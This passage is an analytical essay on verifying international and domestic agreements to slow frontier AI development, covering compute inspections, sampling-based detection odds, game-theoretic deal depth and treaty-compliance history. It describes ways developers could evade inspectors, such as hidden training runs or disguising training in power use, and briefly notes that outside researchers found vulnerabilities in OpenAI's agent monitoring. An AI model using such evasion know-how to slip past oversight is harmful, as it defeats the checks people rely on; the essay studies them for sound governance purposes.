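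Better instruments would not help much with the last two rows of the table. A team can work hard on alignment for two years and find nothing, and its records may look like those of a team the company set up for show.

### Checking a training run, step by step

Training runs are a more promising target for verification because they need so much hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

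Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing that anyone may use to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to cheat. A developer could lie about a declared run, declare a run honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rule, run something undeclared in a known data centre, or use a data centre that nobody knows about.

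Owners of AI chips first declare how many they have and where, and keep a record of what the chips do. For a training run, the record includes the code, the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training, so that someone else can repeat any part of the run. Inspectors visit the data centres, check the identity numbers on a random sample of chips, and install cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed afterwards.

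A developer will not want to hand over its training records, because they contain its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the developer first gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from the records. The string doesn't reveal their contents, but if the developer later alters the records, they will no longer match it.

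The inspectors then choose parts of the run at random. A neutral data centre, which both sides built and guard together, repeats those parts and reports only whether the results match. If a share *f* of the parts is false and the inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, assuming that a repeat always exposes a false part. When 5% are false, repeating 60 parts gives a 95% chance. When 1% are false, repeating 60 gives a 45% chance, and inspectors need about 300 to reach 95%. Sampling therefore catches big lies more easily than small ones. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to fool the repeat.

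Even a perfect match proves only that the declared run took place, and the chips may also have done other work. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors can explain 95% of what they did over three months. The unexplained 5% equals 5,000 chips running for three months. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips over several months as large-scale use, so a developer could fit a serious violation into that 5%.

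Honest developers will also have gaps between the number of operations they declare and the number their chips perform. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, because repeating some calculations saves memory. A dishonest developer could give the same explanation but use the extra 0.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train another model.

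Inspectors can narrow the gap by making some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The chips could still answer customers' questions in text, but they couldn't exchange the much larger updates that a big training run needs. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see the code. The limit would hinder models that handle images or video, and it would stop working if engineers learned to train with much less communication between groups.

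Measuring electricity is less intrusive. But Scher and Thiergart thought a government could disguise training as ordinary use by running it about 20% slower, a slowdown it could easily accept. They suggest that an inspector read the code once while recording the power use, and compare later readings with that pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tries this kind of measurement on recordings from an Nvidia H200 chip, some of them with training hidden inside declared customer use. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains how cloud companies could use other information they already have to work out what type of job a customer is running and how much computing it takes, though this helps less when the developer owns the data centre.

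Finding undeclared computing is probably the weakest part of verification. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, since fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips. But millions of AI chips already existed when they wrote, and they knew of no central record of their locations. To find untracked chips, inspectors would depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

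A sensible cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected. If repeating parts of a run would expose a false record 95% of the time, but a search would find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the detection probability *p* for the whole scheme is about 20%.

### What inspectors can do before the technology is ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long it would take to get each method ready.

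| Method | Estimated time | What the inspected party has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centres | Under a year | Visits |
| Keeping a registry of what chips do | Under a year | Detailed, highly private records |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Under a year | Visits and cameras |
| Comparing power use with a known pattern | Under two years | Temporary access to code |
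| Repeating parts of a training run | One to five years | Use of its code and data in a trusted data centre |
| Locating chips by their response times to servers | Two to four years | Secure chips that report to those servers |
| Secure devices that monitor or restrict chips | Two to five years | New hardware |

Giving inspectors more access can often replace verification technology. For example, an inspector who may read all the code on a cluster doesn't need a secure device to classify the work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without such access or special tools, even a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing.

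A complete shutdown is one of the most demanding terms anyone could propose, but at known sites it is also one of the easiest to check. A data centre without power isn't training anything, and inspectors can confirm from its electricity supply that it is off. A shutdown would be extremely expensive, because the same chips serve customers. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, says he is not an expert but thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would allow them to turn back on.

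The think tank IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable international deal today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutdowns, which would pause AI development instead of pacing it. Harack and colleagues likewise judge that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort. Their estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and little loss of efficiency when developers spread training over many small sites.

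Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips, for instance on network equipment, after as little as several months of focused work, but they say nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to do this everywhere. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use now, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

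### What an inspector might take away

A company may refuse a check even if it works. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether hardware methods are technically feasible, and the 2026 paper leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. The most important objection is that inspectors learn information the company may want to keep private.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose 2019 work Baker and colleagues cite, argued that arms control monitoring good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. Two countries that both want a deal may therefore fail to reach one, because weak monitoring would allow cheating and strong monitoring would make them vulnerable.

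Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 10 to each of two developers, but only if *p* is at least 0.8. If an inspection that good leaks secrets worth 4, they should sign. If it leaks secrets worth 12, they shouldn't, even if neither intends to cheat. A tool that reduced the leak to 3 would make the deal worthwhile without changing what the developers want. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar condition in a formal model of two countries, which can cooperate as long as each gains at least as much from the deal as it must spend on enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive.

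Leaks matter most for model weights and training methods. Weights are large files, so a developer can protect them by keeping them on guarded machines and limiting how much data leaves the building. A training method may be an idea that an engineer could explain in a short conversation, and an inspector who understands it will still know it after the inspection ends. The pace of research is therefore especially awkward to verify, because inspectors would have to understand the discoveries that companies most want to hide.

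The locations and numbers of chips are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors could probably begin with this information, but they couldn't learn from it how the chips were being used.

Confidential computing is the main technical method for checking a promise without revealing the data behind it. Both sides read a program in advance, and a chip with security features then runs it on one side's encrypted data, which the other side can't see. The program releases only a result, which can be as short as "pass" or "fail". Recent Nvidia chips have these features, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers them usable now, on a limited scale, for work that isn't very sensitive. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic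 and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

Attackers could probably hack the current versions of the chips. The inspected government would have the chips in its own buildings, and the other side might suspect the manufacturer of building in a backdoor. A company testing its model with a friendly regulator can accept these risks more easily than two rival governments can.

Independent assessors can see secrets that a rival can't and report only their conclusion. But Anthropic still doesn't show METR its models' architecture, and a developer in Beijing may have little reason to believe an American nonprofit. For agreements between governments, Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. IFP describes a more speculative option, an AI system that inspects the data, answers the agreed question and then has its memory wiped.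 Both sides would have to trust that system, which may be difficult if they made the agreement because they don't trust AI.

### How long the choice might last

If money and access can soon make ambitious terms checkable, developers won't have to choose permanently between a weak agreement with inspectors and an ambitious one without them. How much this helps depends on how soon the verification tools are ready.

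Engineers made some progress on verification in 2026. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including unfavorable ones. Both firms develop this technology, so the attackers' results will be better evidence than the firms' own optimistic claims. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a chip that both sides trust, but it doesn't address hidden clusters.

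The field is still tiny, with barely 50 people worldwide by some optimistic measures, according to IFP, which in August considered none of the technologies mature. A workshop in May drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but it covered assurance more broadly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that international proposals depend on tools that don't yet exist at the quality governments would need.

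Testing is expensive for a university but cheap compared with the billions of dollars the AI industry already spends on frontier training and deployment. IFP says that one rack of advanced hardware can cost over $3 million and that an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. It wants government, companies and philanthropists to form a consortium that would pay for test clusters, prizes for people who defeat the checks, and a pilot data centre whose work others can verify. Trying to defeat the checks is necessary, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that publishing the research could also help evaders.

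Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure device, which sits beside an AI chip, in less than two years. Two years later, no mature version exists. This is weak evidence against their estimate, because they assumed strong political support and the field has had little. It is better evidence that the tools won't arrive on schedule unless someone pays for them.

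The delay may make cooperation impossible. In Gan's model, computing keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, and others have less time to respond. In one of his examples, cooperation is possible only through month 18.9. That figure depends on the numbers he chose, but other estimates also leave little time. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. Five years of serious work on verification, starting in January 2027, would not finish until the end of 2031.

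A deal among American developers could come much sooner. The three big technical studies of verification mainly cover cheating by governments, which can spend billions on hiding a data centre and threaten anyone who talks. Employees of a California company can resign and speak to reporters, and a court can punish the company if it lies to a regulator. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be possible today without new technology, though it might put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. To check terms such as a cap on research computing, auditors could start with the companies' own records, if the companies give them access.

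## When a weak checked deal is worth more than a strong unchecked one

Auditors who rely on a company's own records will miss some cheating. A deal can still work, because a company that faces a fair chance of discovery may decide that cheating isn't worth the risk. But the stricter the deal, the more a company gains by breaking it, so imperfect auditors can support only a certain amount of restraint. A simple game shows how that amount depends on the auditors. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates about real companies.

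### A game between two developers

Two developers agree to hold back by the same amount. Each gains when the other holds back, because the rival's models are less dangerous and it feels less pressure to rush. But each also loses research and delays products by holding back itself. The first bit of restraint sacrifices little, since a company gives up its least valuable work first, and every further bit sacrifices more than the last.

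The developers face this choice again every period, for example every quarter. A developer that cheats avoids the burden of complying and still benefits from the other's restraint. If auditors catch it, the deal ends for good and both developers race, a punishment that game theorists call a grim trigger.

The depth of the deal, *d*, runs from 0 (no restraint) to 1 (a complete halt). In each period a developer gains *bd* from the other's compliance and loses *kd*² by complying, so each gains *bd* − *kd*² if both comply. The payoff from racing is set to zero. Auditors catch a cheat with probability *p* in each period. The discount factor, *δ*, measures how much a developer values the next period compared with this one. At *δ* = 0.9, a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

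Cheating for one period saves *kd*². With probability *p* it also ends the deal, whose benefits from the next period onwards are worth *δ*(*bd* − *kd*²)/(1 − *δ*) today. A purely self-interested developer therefore complies as long as

*kd*² ≤ *p* × *δ*(*bd* − *kd*²)/(1 − *δ*).

Dividing both sides by *d* and rearranging gives the greatest depth that self-interest sustains:

*d*∗ = (*b*/*k*) × *δp* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *p*)).

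With *b* and *k* both set at 10, the greatest depth comes out as follows.

| Chance of catching a cheat in each period | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.8 | *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Developers who care a lot about the future can sustain a moderate deal even with poor auditors, while those who don't can sustain only a shallow one, even with good auditors.

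Developers wouldn't always want the deepest deal they could sustain. With these numbers, a deal is worth most at a depth of 0.5, because beyond that point the losses from further restraint exceed the gains. Auditors can support this deal at *δ* = 0.9 with only an 11% chance of catching a cheat each period, but at *δ* = 0.5 they would have to catch every cheat immediately.

If nobody checks, the greatest depth is zero, so a company that cared only about its own gains would break any unchecked deal. Real companies may still keep one because their leaders are honest, their staff would object to breaking it, or they fear what they are building. The game doesn't include these reasons, so the chance that an unchecked deal holds has to be estimated separately.

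### Fast progress and decisive leads

Even a patient company can have a low *δ* if the deal might soon stop mattering. Suppose that each quarter there is a 50% chance that one developer gets so far ahead that nothing its rivals do afterwards matters. The deal then has only a 50% chance of still mattering next quarter, so *δ* can't be above 0.5. Developers who expect AI to automate AI research within a year or two are in roughly this position.

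*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind. After the fifth round, the game has a 20% chance of ending each round, which corresponds to a *δ* of 0.8. A player who acts safely pays 1 and moves one step along the track, while an unsafe player pays nothing and moves one and a half steps. The prize is 4 for each round and 100 for the race. The game lasts nine rounds on average, so the round prizes total about 36, much less than the prize for winning the race.

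A prize like that adds to the temptation to cheat, and lowering *δ* doesn't capture this. In Gan's model, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each of two countries, an open race is worth 1.0, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detecting it in time reaches 32%. If a successful advance were worth 5 instead, the chance would have to reach 63%.

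Inspectors who detect only 32% of cheating attempts can still deter cheating, but everyone's safety would then depend on both governments calculating as they do in the model. A leader who cheated because he overestimated his chance of hiding it would probably get away with it, since 68% of attempts would succeed. Cutting that rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and in Gan's example neither country would pay for even twice as much.

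Close rivals have less time to react to cheating. In Gan's analysis, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The developers' view of the danger may matter as much as the inspectors do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance capabilities while safety research moves at its own steady pace. If capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm sees what its rival releases but learns about the rival's internal models only after a delay.

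When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown however short the delay is. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain one however long the delay is, because neither firm wants to run ahead into danger. Between these levels, they can sustain one only if the delay is short. So transparency about internal models makes the most difference when the firms are worried, but not worried enough to hold back without it. Even then, transparency doesn't guarantee a slowdown, because a firm that expects its rival to race still does best by racing too.

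More transparency can also do harm. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If the firms trust each other moderately, this can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped early. Detection has to become faster still before early stopping is stable again. The simple game leaves out this problem because it starts after both developers have agreed to hold back.

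### The price of giving up the checks

Suppose negotiators can choose between a checked deal at a depth of 0.2 and an unchecked one at 0.5. The checked deal can hold if auditors have about a 3% chance of catching a cheat each period at *δ* = 0.9, or 25% at *δ* = 0.5. The checked deal is worth 10 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.2² = 1.6 to each party per period, and the unchecked deal is worth 2.5 if both keep it.

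If the unchecked deal fails and both companies go back to racing, each gets zero. The unchecked deal then needs a 1.6/2.5 = 64% chance of being kept to be worth as much as the checked one.

It could also fail in a worse way, because without checks an honest developer might keep complying long after its rival had stopped. It would lose 2.5 per period through its own restraint and get nothing back. If *q* is the chance that the rival complies, the honest developer expects 2.5*q* − 2.5(1 − *q*), which reaches 1.6 only when *q* is 82%.

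The record since 2023 doesn't suggest odds this good for deep promises. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and former staff say OpenAI broke its promise about computing power. But each company made its promise alone, and rivals might feel more bound by a mutual deal.

The comparison also depends heavily on how weak the checked deal is. At a depth of 0.05, it would be worth only about 0.48 per period. The unchecked deal would then need a 19% chance of being kept if failure meant a return to racing, or 60% if it meant complying alone. Someone who thinks that a 14-day wait changes almost nothing can reasonably prefer a stronger unchecked deal, even if it will probably fail. These figures assume that neither deal changes, but a checked deal that later became stricter would be worth more.

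### What if a little restraint brings no safety?

The comparison so far assumes that twice as much restraint brings twice as much benefit. That assumption fails for Häggström's driver in the fog near the Grand Canyon, who gains nothing by slowing down a little because the car still goes over the edge.

Suppose that restraint below a depth of 0.4 brings no safety. Each developer still gives up 0.4 per period under the checked deal at 0.2, now for no benefit, so they would be better off without it. The unchecked deal at 0.5 is still worth 2.5 if both keep it. If developers lose nothing when it fails, it is worth signing at any chance of success, and if failure leaves a developer complying alone, it is worth signing when that chance is above 50%. This is a much stronger objection to weak deals than that they achieve little, because good inspectors can't rescue a deal whose terms are useless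 even when everyone follows them.

Better inspection could still make a useful deal possible. At *δ* = 0.9, a 5% chance of catching a cheat supports a depth of only 0.31, which is below the threshold. Raising the chance to 7.5% makes a depth of 0.4 sustainable, and that deal is worth 2.4 to each party. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a related reason for some optimism about ambitious agreements: the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more a country endangers itself by abandoning it.

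People who are unsure whether benefits are graded or start at a threshold can still compare the deals. If the only possible threshold is 0.4, the checked deal is worth signing when the chance of graded benefits is above 20%. When that chance is 50%, the deal's average value is 0.6. An unchecked deal at 0.5 would need a 24% chance of being kept to match that value, or 62% if failure meant that a developer complied alone.

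There may also be a threshold that nobody can locate, as in *Racing to Ruin*, where disaster strikes when the technology crosses an unknown level. In the simpler game, suppose the depth a deal needs to work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. A deal at 0.2 then has a 25% chance of being enough, so its average benefit is 0.5, against the 0.4 given up. Uncertainty therefore makes the weak deal worth signing, but only barely. A deal at 0.5 would be worth about six times as much if both parties kept it.

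### Evidence about which kind of benefit AI restraint brings

Formal models can't settle whether the benefits are graded, because whoever builds the model has to assume an answer. Gan assumes that unrestrained development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that safety research steadily reduces the danger. In his main case, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race, 27% if they pause together for 12 months, and 7% if they pause for 24. These benefits are large and graded, but they depend on his assumption that the danger ends for everyone when one country safely reaches AI that surpasses human experts. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it gets there too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

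Fudenberg and Koh's model of the two firms allows for both kinds of benefit. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the firms start level with it but slow down to 90% of their top speed. They still get ahead of safety research. If being ahead is equally dangerous at any distance, the slowdown doesn't reduce the risk. If the danger grows in proportion to the distance, the slowdown cuts the risk by a fifth at every date.

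There is a little practical evidence that short delays can help. METR and Redwood Research needed only three weeks to find several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. A two-week wait could give people time to find and fix problems like these before a new model starts work on its successors. But the researchers found those vulnerabilities without a slowdown, so a wait helps only if people use the extra time well.

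The case for a threshold depends more on what AI may soon be able to do. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear within a narrow range of his measure of progress. If dangerous abilities arrived that suddenly, a limit set just above that range would achieve far less than one set just below it. And if Westover is right that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model, another two weeks probably won't be enough time to make one.

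A deal's benefits probably increase gradually with its strength when it addresses faults that engineers already know how to look for, such as weak monitoring and poor security. A deal may need to reach some threshold of strength before it helps with the harder problem of making highly capable models pursue what people intend. A modest deal could therefore prevent some accidents but do almost nothing about the outcome its critics fear most.

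### When compliance shows only that the deal was easy

If companies sign a weak deal and keep it, they may conclude that they can trust each other with more. Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Researchers often called the managerial school had found that governments usually keep their treaties without much threat of punishment, and concluded that governments should put more effort into solving problems together and less into enforcement.

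Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but thought it might show only that the treaties were easy to keep. They imagined a school board member who hears that orchestras in her district make few mistakes although the schools have cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and Downs and colleagues argued that most asked for "only modest departures" from what governments would have done anyway.

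They supported this with a game about two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. If one country breaks a deal to cut tariffs, the other suspends its own cuts for a time. With a *δ* of 0.95, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and even the threat of a permanent one can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. Their game varies the length of the punishment instead of the chance of detection. In both games, though, deeper deals need stronger protection because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal.

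Downs and colleagues also pointed to trade agreements, where enforcement had become stricter as the terms became deeper. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a country accused of breaking the rules could block a ruling against it, and members authorized retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper terms in the 1990s, they created the World Trade Organization, where approval to retaliate is automatic unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper terms would have been impossible without this change. The negotiators may simply have wanted both, but this history is no evidence that deeper cooperation can do without enforcement.

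This is a good reason not to read much into compliance with the White House accord. If all six companies hire an auditor by the end of December, they will have shown that they can do something fairly easy, which is little evidence of whether they would obey a cap on research computing. Before it signed, Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators more access than the accord requires, so this term required almost no change from Anthropic. It may require more from a signatory that had no such plans.

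### Why parties break their promises

Downs and colleagues were answering *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), which argued that governments seldom break treaties because they have calculated that it serves their interests. More often, in its account, the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the necessary changes take longer than the treaty allows.

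Chayes and Chayes also gave reasons to expect compliance without threats. Governments mostly sign treaties that suit them, and reconsidering every promise would take time officials don't have. Once a rule exists, bureaucracies tend to follow it, and an official who wants to break it openly has to persuade everyone else. Chayes and Chayes admitted that they could not prove a general tendency to comply by counting cases. They asked, for example, how anyone should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

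Several failures by AI developers fit their account. The phrase "employee-like access" was ambiguous, and Anthropic's exemption for safety research could cause similar arguments about its 14-day wait. Some companies published their safety frameworks late, perhaps partly because they lacked time and staff. And no company can reliably keep a promise to have adequate safeguards for a very capable model if nobody knows how to build them. Penalties would do little to prevent this kind of failure, but research might help a lot.

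But parties can also use ambiguity to get around a rule. Chayes and Chayes describe how GATT banned import quotas, so American trade lawyers arranged for Japanese steel producers to limit their sales "voluntarily". An AI company could similarly use an exemption for safety research to get around an agreement's limits.

The failure of OpenAI's superalignment promise fits Downs and colleagues' argument better. The vague timetable gave the company an excuse, but it does not explain why its leaders reportedly kept refusing the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI had computing power and apparently preferred to use it for something else. Honouring the promise would have been expensive, and nobody outside the company could see whether it was doing so. The simple game predicts cheating under those conditions.

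Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can work well without perfect compliance, just as American highways can work well even when drivers average about ten miles per hour over the limit. How much cheating a deal can tolerate depends on what the other parties are relying on. A company that ended a 14-day wait a day early would do little harm, but a single hidden training run could ruin a deal to stop at a common capability limit. Deep AI agreements may therefore need stricter compliance than most treaties, as well as being harder to keep.

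For these two deals, the disagreement is about how likely companies are to keep an unchecked promise that costs them a lot. Habit, internal rules and conscientious staff are good reasons to think the chance is above zero, and they may be enough to make companies keep a promise that costs little. But the unchecked deal at depth 0.5 costs each company 2.5 per period, about six times as much as the checked one at 0.2. High compliance with undemanding treaties is weak evidence that companies would keep the unchecked deal 64% of the time, let alone 82%.

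Deeper deals can also become possible without more inspection. Downs and colleagues concede that new ideas, new technology and changes in prices have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. In the game, an invention that halved what players lose by showing restraint would double the depth that self-interest sustains. At *δ* = 0.9 and a 5% chance of catching a cheat, that depth would rise from 0.31 to 0.62 with the same auditors.

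## How a small verified deal could grow into a larger one

Supporters of modest deals expect a small deal to lead to a stricter one, without waiting for an invention that makes restraint easier. This could happen in four ways. The parties may learn whom they can trust. They may train inspectors and build tools that can check terms that are harder to verify. Companies, staff and customers may begin to benefit from the deal and so defend it. Or negotiators may write the stricter terms into the original text, with dates for when they take effect. Progress in one of these ways doesn't guarantee progress in the others.

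### Learning whom to trust

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a way to build trust in small steps, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued that each side answered every move by the other with a similar one, so the same habit that drove the arms race might also reverse it. One government would take a peaceful step that its rival could copy, such as withdrawing from some foreign bases.

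Under the rules in Osgood's 1962 book, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a government should announce each step beforehand, invite a response, and keep going for a considerable time even if none comes at first. It should take bigger risks only as its opponent reciprocates. The Belfer Center explains that the steps should also be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe. *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961) said earlier American and Soviet gestures failed partly because the governments had neither announced them in advance nor spelled out how the other side might respond.

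Anthropic's 14-day wait follows much of this advice. Amodei announced it publicly, committed Anthropic without waiting for anyone else, and chose a step that OpenAI could easily copy. Osgood would probably have wanted him to add what Anthropic would do if OpenAI copied it, such as lengthen its wait to 30 days. A more serious difference is that OpenAI can't see whether Anthropic is waiting, whereas the Soviet Union could see whether American troops had left a base.

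Others may learn little about a company from seeing it keep a promise. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) uses a formal model to show that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. If an untrustworthy party would take the same step just as willingly, the step is not evidence of trustworthiness.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is reliable, meaning that the rival would keep any term it signs. If an unreliable rival would keep an easy term 90% of the time, seeing the rival keep it raises the developer's estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 53%. If an unreliable rival would keep a demanding term only 30% of the time, seeing the rival keep that term raises the estimate to 77%.

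Those figures assume that inspectors discover every breach. If they don't, the developer knows only that nobody has reported one, which is weaker evidence.

| Belief that the rival is reliable, after no reported breach | Inspectors catch every breach | Inspectors catch half | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap term, which an unreliable rival keeps 90% of the time | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Costly term, which an unreliable rival keeps 30% of the time | 77% | 61% | 50% |

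An ambitious promise that nobody checks therefore builds no trust either, however much a company would give up by keeping it.

A developer could try to learn more about a rival's reliability by agreeing to a series of terms that require little sacrifice. It would take about a dozen of these to provide as much evidence as one that requires a large sacrifice, assuming an unreliable rival decides afresh each time whether to comply. A rival waiting for a better opportunity to cheat would comply with all twelve.

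*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) models a long partnership between two parties who don't know each other's intentions. In the best arrangements, they generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. Good and bad partners soon become easy to tell apart, and two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first. According to a research summary on Grantome, a party with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may reveal itself by cheating early, while the stakes are still low.

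A small deal exposes an unreliable company early only if the stakes rise slowly enough that the company would rather cheat now than wait. Suppose the company can gain 1 by cheating this quarter or 1.5 by cheating next quarter, and values next quarter's gains at 90% of this quarter's. Waiting is worth 1.35, so the company behaves well for now and its rival doesn't learn that it is unreliable. If cheating next quarter would bring only 1.05, waiting is worth about 0.95 and the company cheats at once. A company that expects the race to end soon, and so values next quarter's gains at only 50%, cheats at once in both cases. Fast AI progress may therefore expose unreliable companies sooner, although it also makes larger deals harder to sustain.

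*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested a two-round version of Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Yoder and Haynes made some players reliable by paying them $1 if both sides cooperated and 67 cents if they betrayed a cooperative partner. They made others unreliable by swapping the two amounts. Players knew only the odds that their partner was reliable. The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth to twice those in the second.

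Reliable players accounted for fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth least, and nearly 85% when it was worth most. Roughly half of all players were reliable, so partners could learn very little from cooperation at low stakes. But high stakes deterred many reliable players from cooperating. Pairs of reliable players cooperated most often in the second round when the stakes in the first had been moderate.

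In Kydd's theory, a first step of the right size always exists, however little the parties trust each other. The payments in this experiment show how hard that size may be to find. If players think there is a one in three chance that their partner is reliable, the first round has to be worth between about 0.7 and 2 times as much as the second. At a one in ten chance, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.25 times. The students did much worse than the theory predicts. When the chance was one in three, pairs of reliable players ended up in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Executives may do better than students playing for a dollar, but a first deal between companies that deeply distrust each other may well fail to build trust.

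### Training inspectors and building tools

A small deal can grow into a deeper one, even if the developers trust each other no more than before, if experience with it makes auditors better at catching cheating. In the earlier game, with *δ* at 0.9, raising the auditors' chance of catching a cheat from 5% to 20% each period would raise the depth the developers can support from 0.31 to 0.64.

During its summer pilot at OpenAI, METR could not disclose redactions. It later secured the right to comment on them at Anthropic, so it seems to have learned from the pilot.

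Small terms build useful skills only if inspectors will need the same skills for larger ones. Auditors who account for all of a company's computing power, for example, learn a great deal about how to enforce a later cap on research computing, even though the accounting itself hardly restrains anyone. They learn nothing about finding a hidden training run by confirming that a company has a board committee. So negotiators who can get only an undemanding term should choose one that gives inspectors good practice. The parties will learn little from it about whether they can trust each other, but it can still help them develop ways to check a more demanding term. Companies will also learn from the inspections, including where inspectors don't look, and this may cancel some of the gain.

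### People who gain from keeping the deal

Trade agreements often grow because businesses come to depend on them. In Chisik's (1998) model, governments start by cutting tariffs a little, and firms invest in serving the partner country's market. Ending the agreement would waste that investment, so each government has more to lose by cheating. The threat of ending the agreement can then support even lower tariffs.

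An AI deal could create similar interests. Assessors would have contracts, verification startups would have customers, and a developer that had paid for a compliance team would want its rivals to pay for one too. Amodei already wants a law that would impose a longer version of Anthropic's wait on every frontier developer.

Exporters profit when tariffs fall further, but an assessor may earn as much from a weak annual audit as from a strict one. Assessors and similar groups would probably defend the existing deal more eagerly than they would campaign for a deeper one. People who lose from slower progress, such as investors and chip makers, can also organize. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, wrote that Kennedy's exchange of gestures with Moscow in 1963 stalled partly because West Germany objected and an election was approaching.

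Investment also makes cooperation harder to reverse, which can help it grow. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. In the best outcomes that treat both players alike, cooperation rises gradually. Neither player can punish the other by cooperating less, so each needs to keep some further cooperation in reserve to reward the other's next increase.

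AI developers can usually back out of their commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, so negotiators would have to write terms that leave a developer worse off if it backs out.

### Writing the stricter terms in advance

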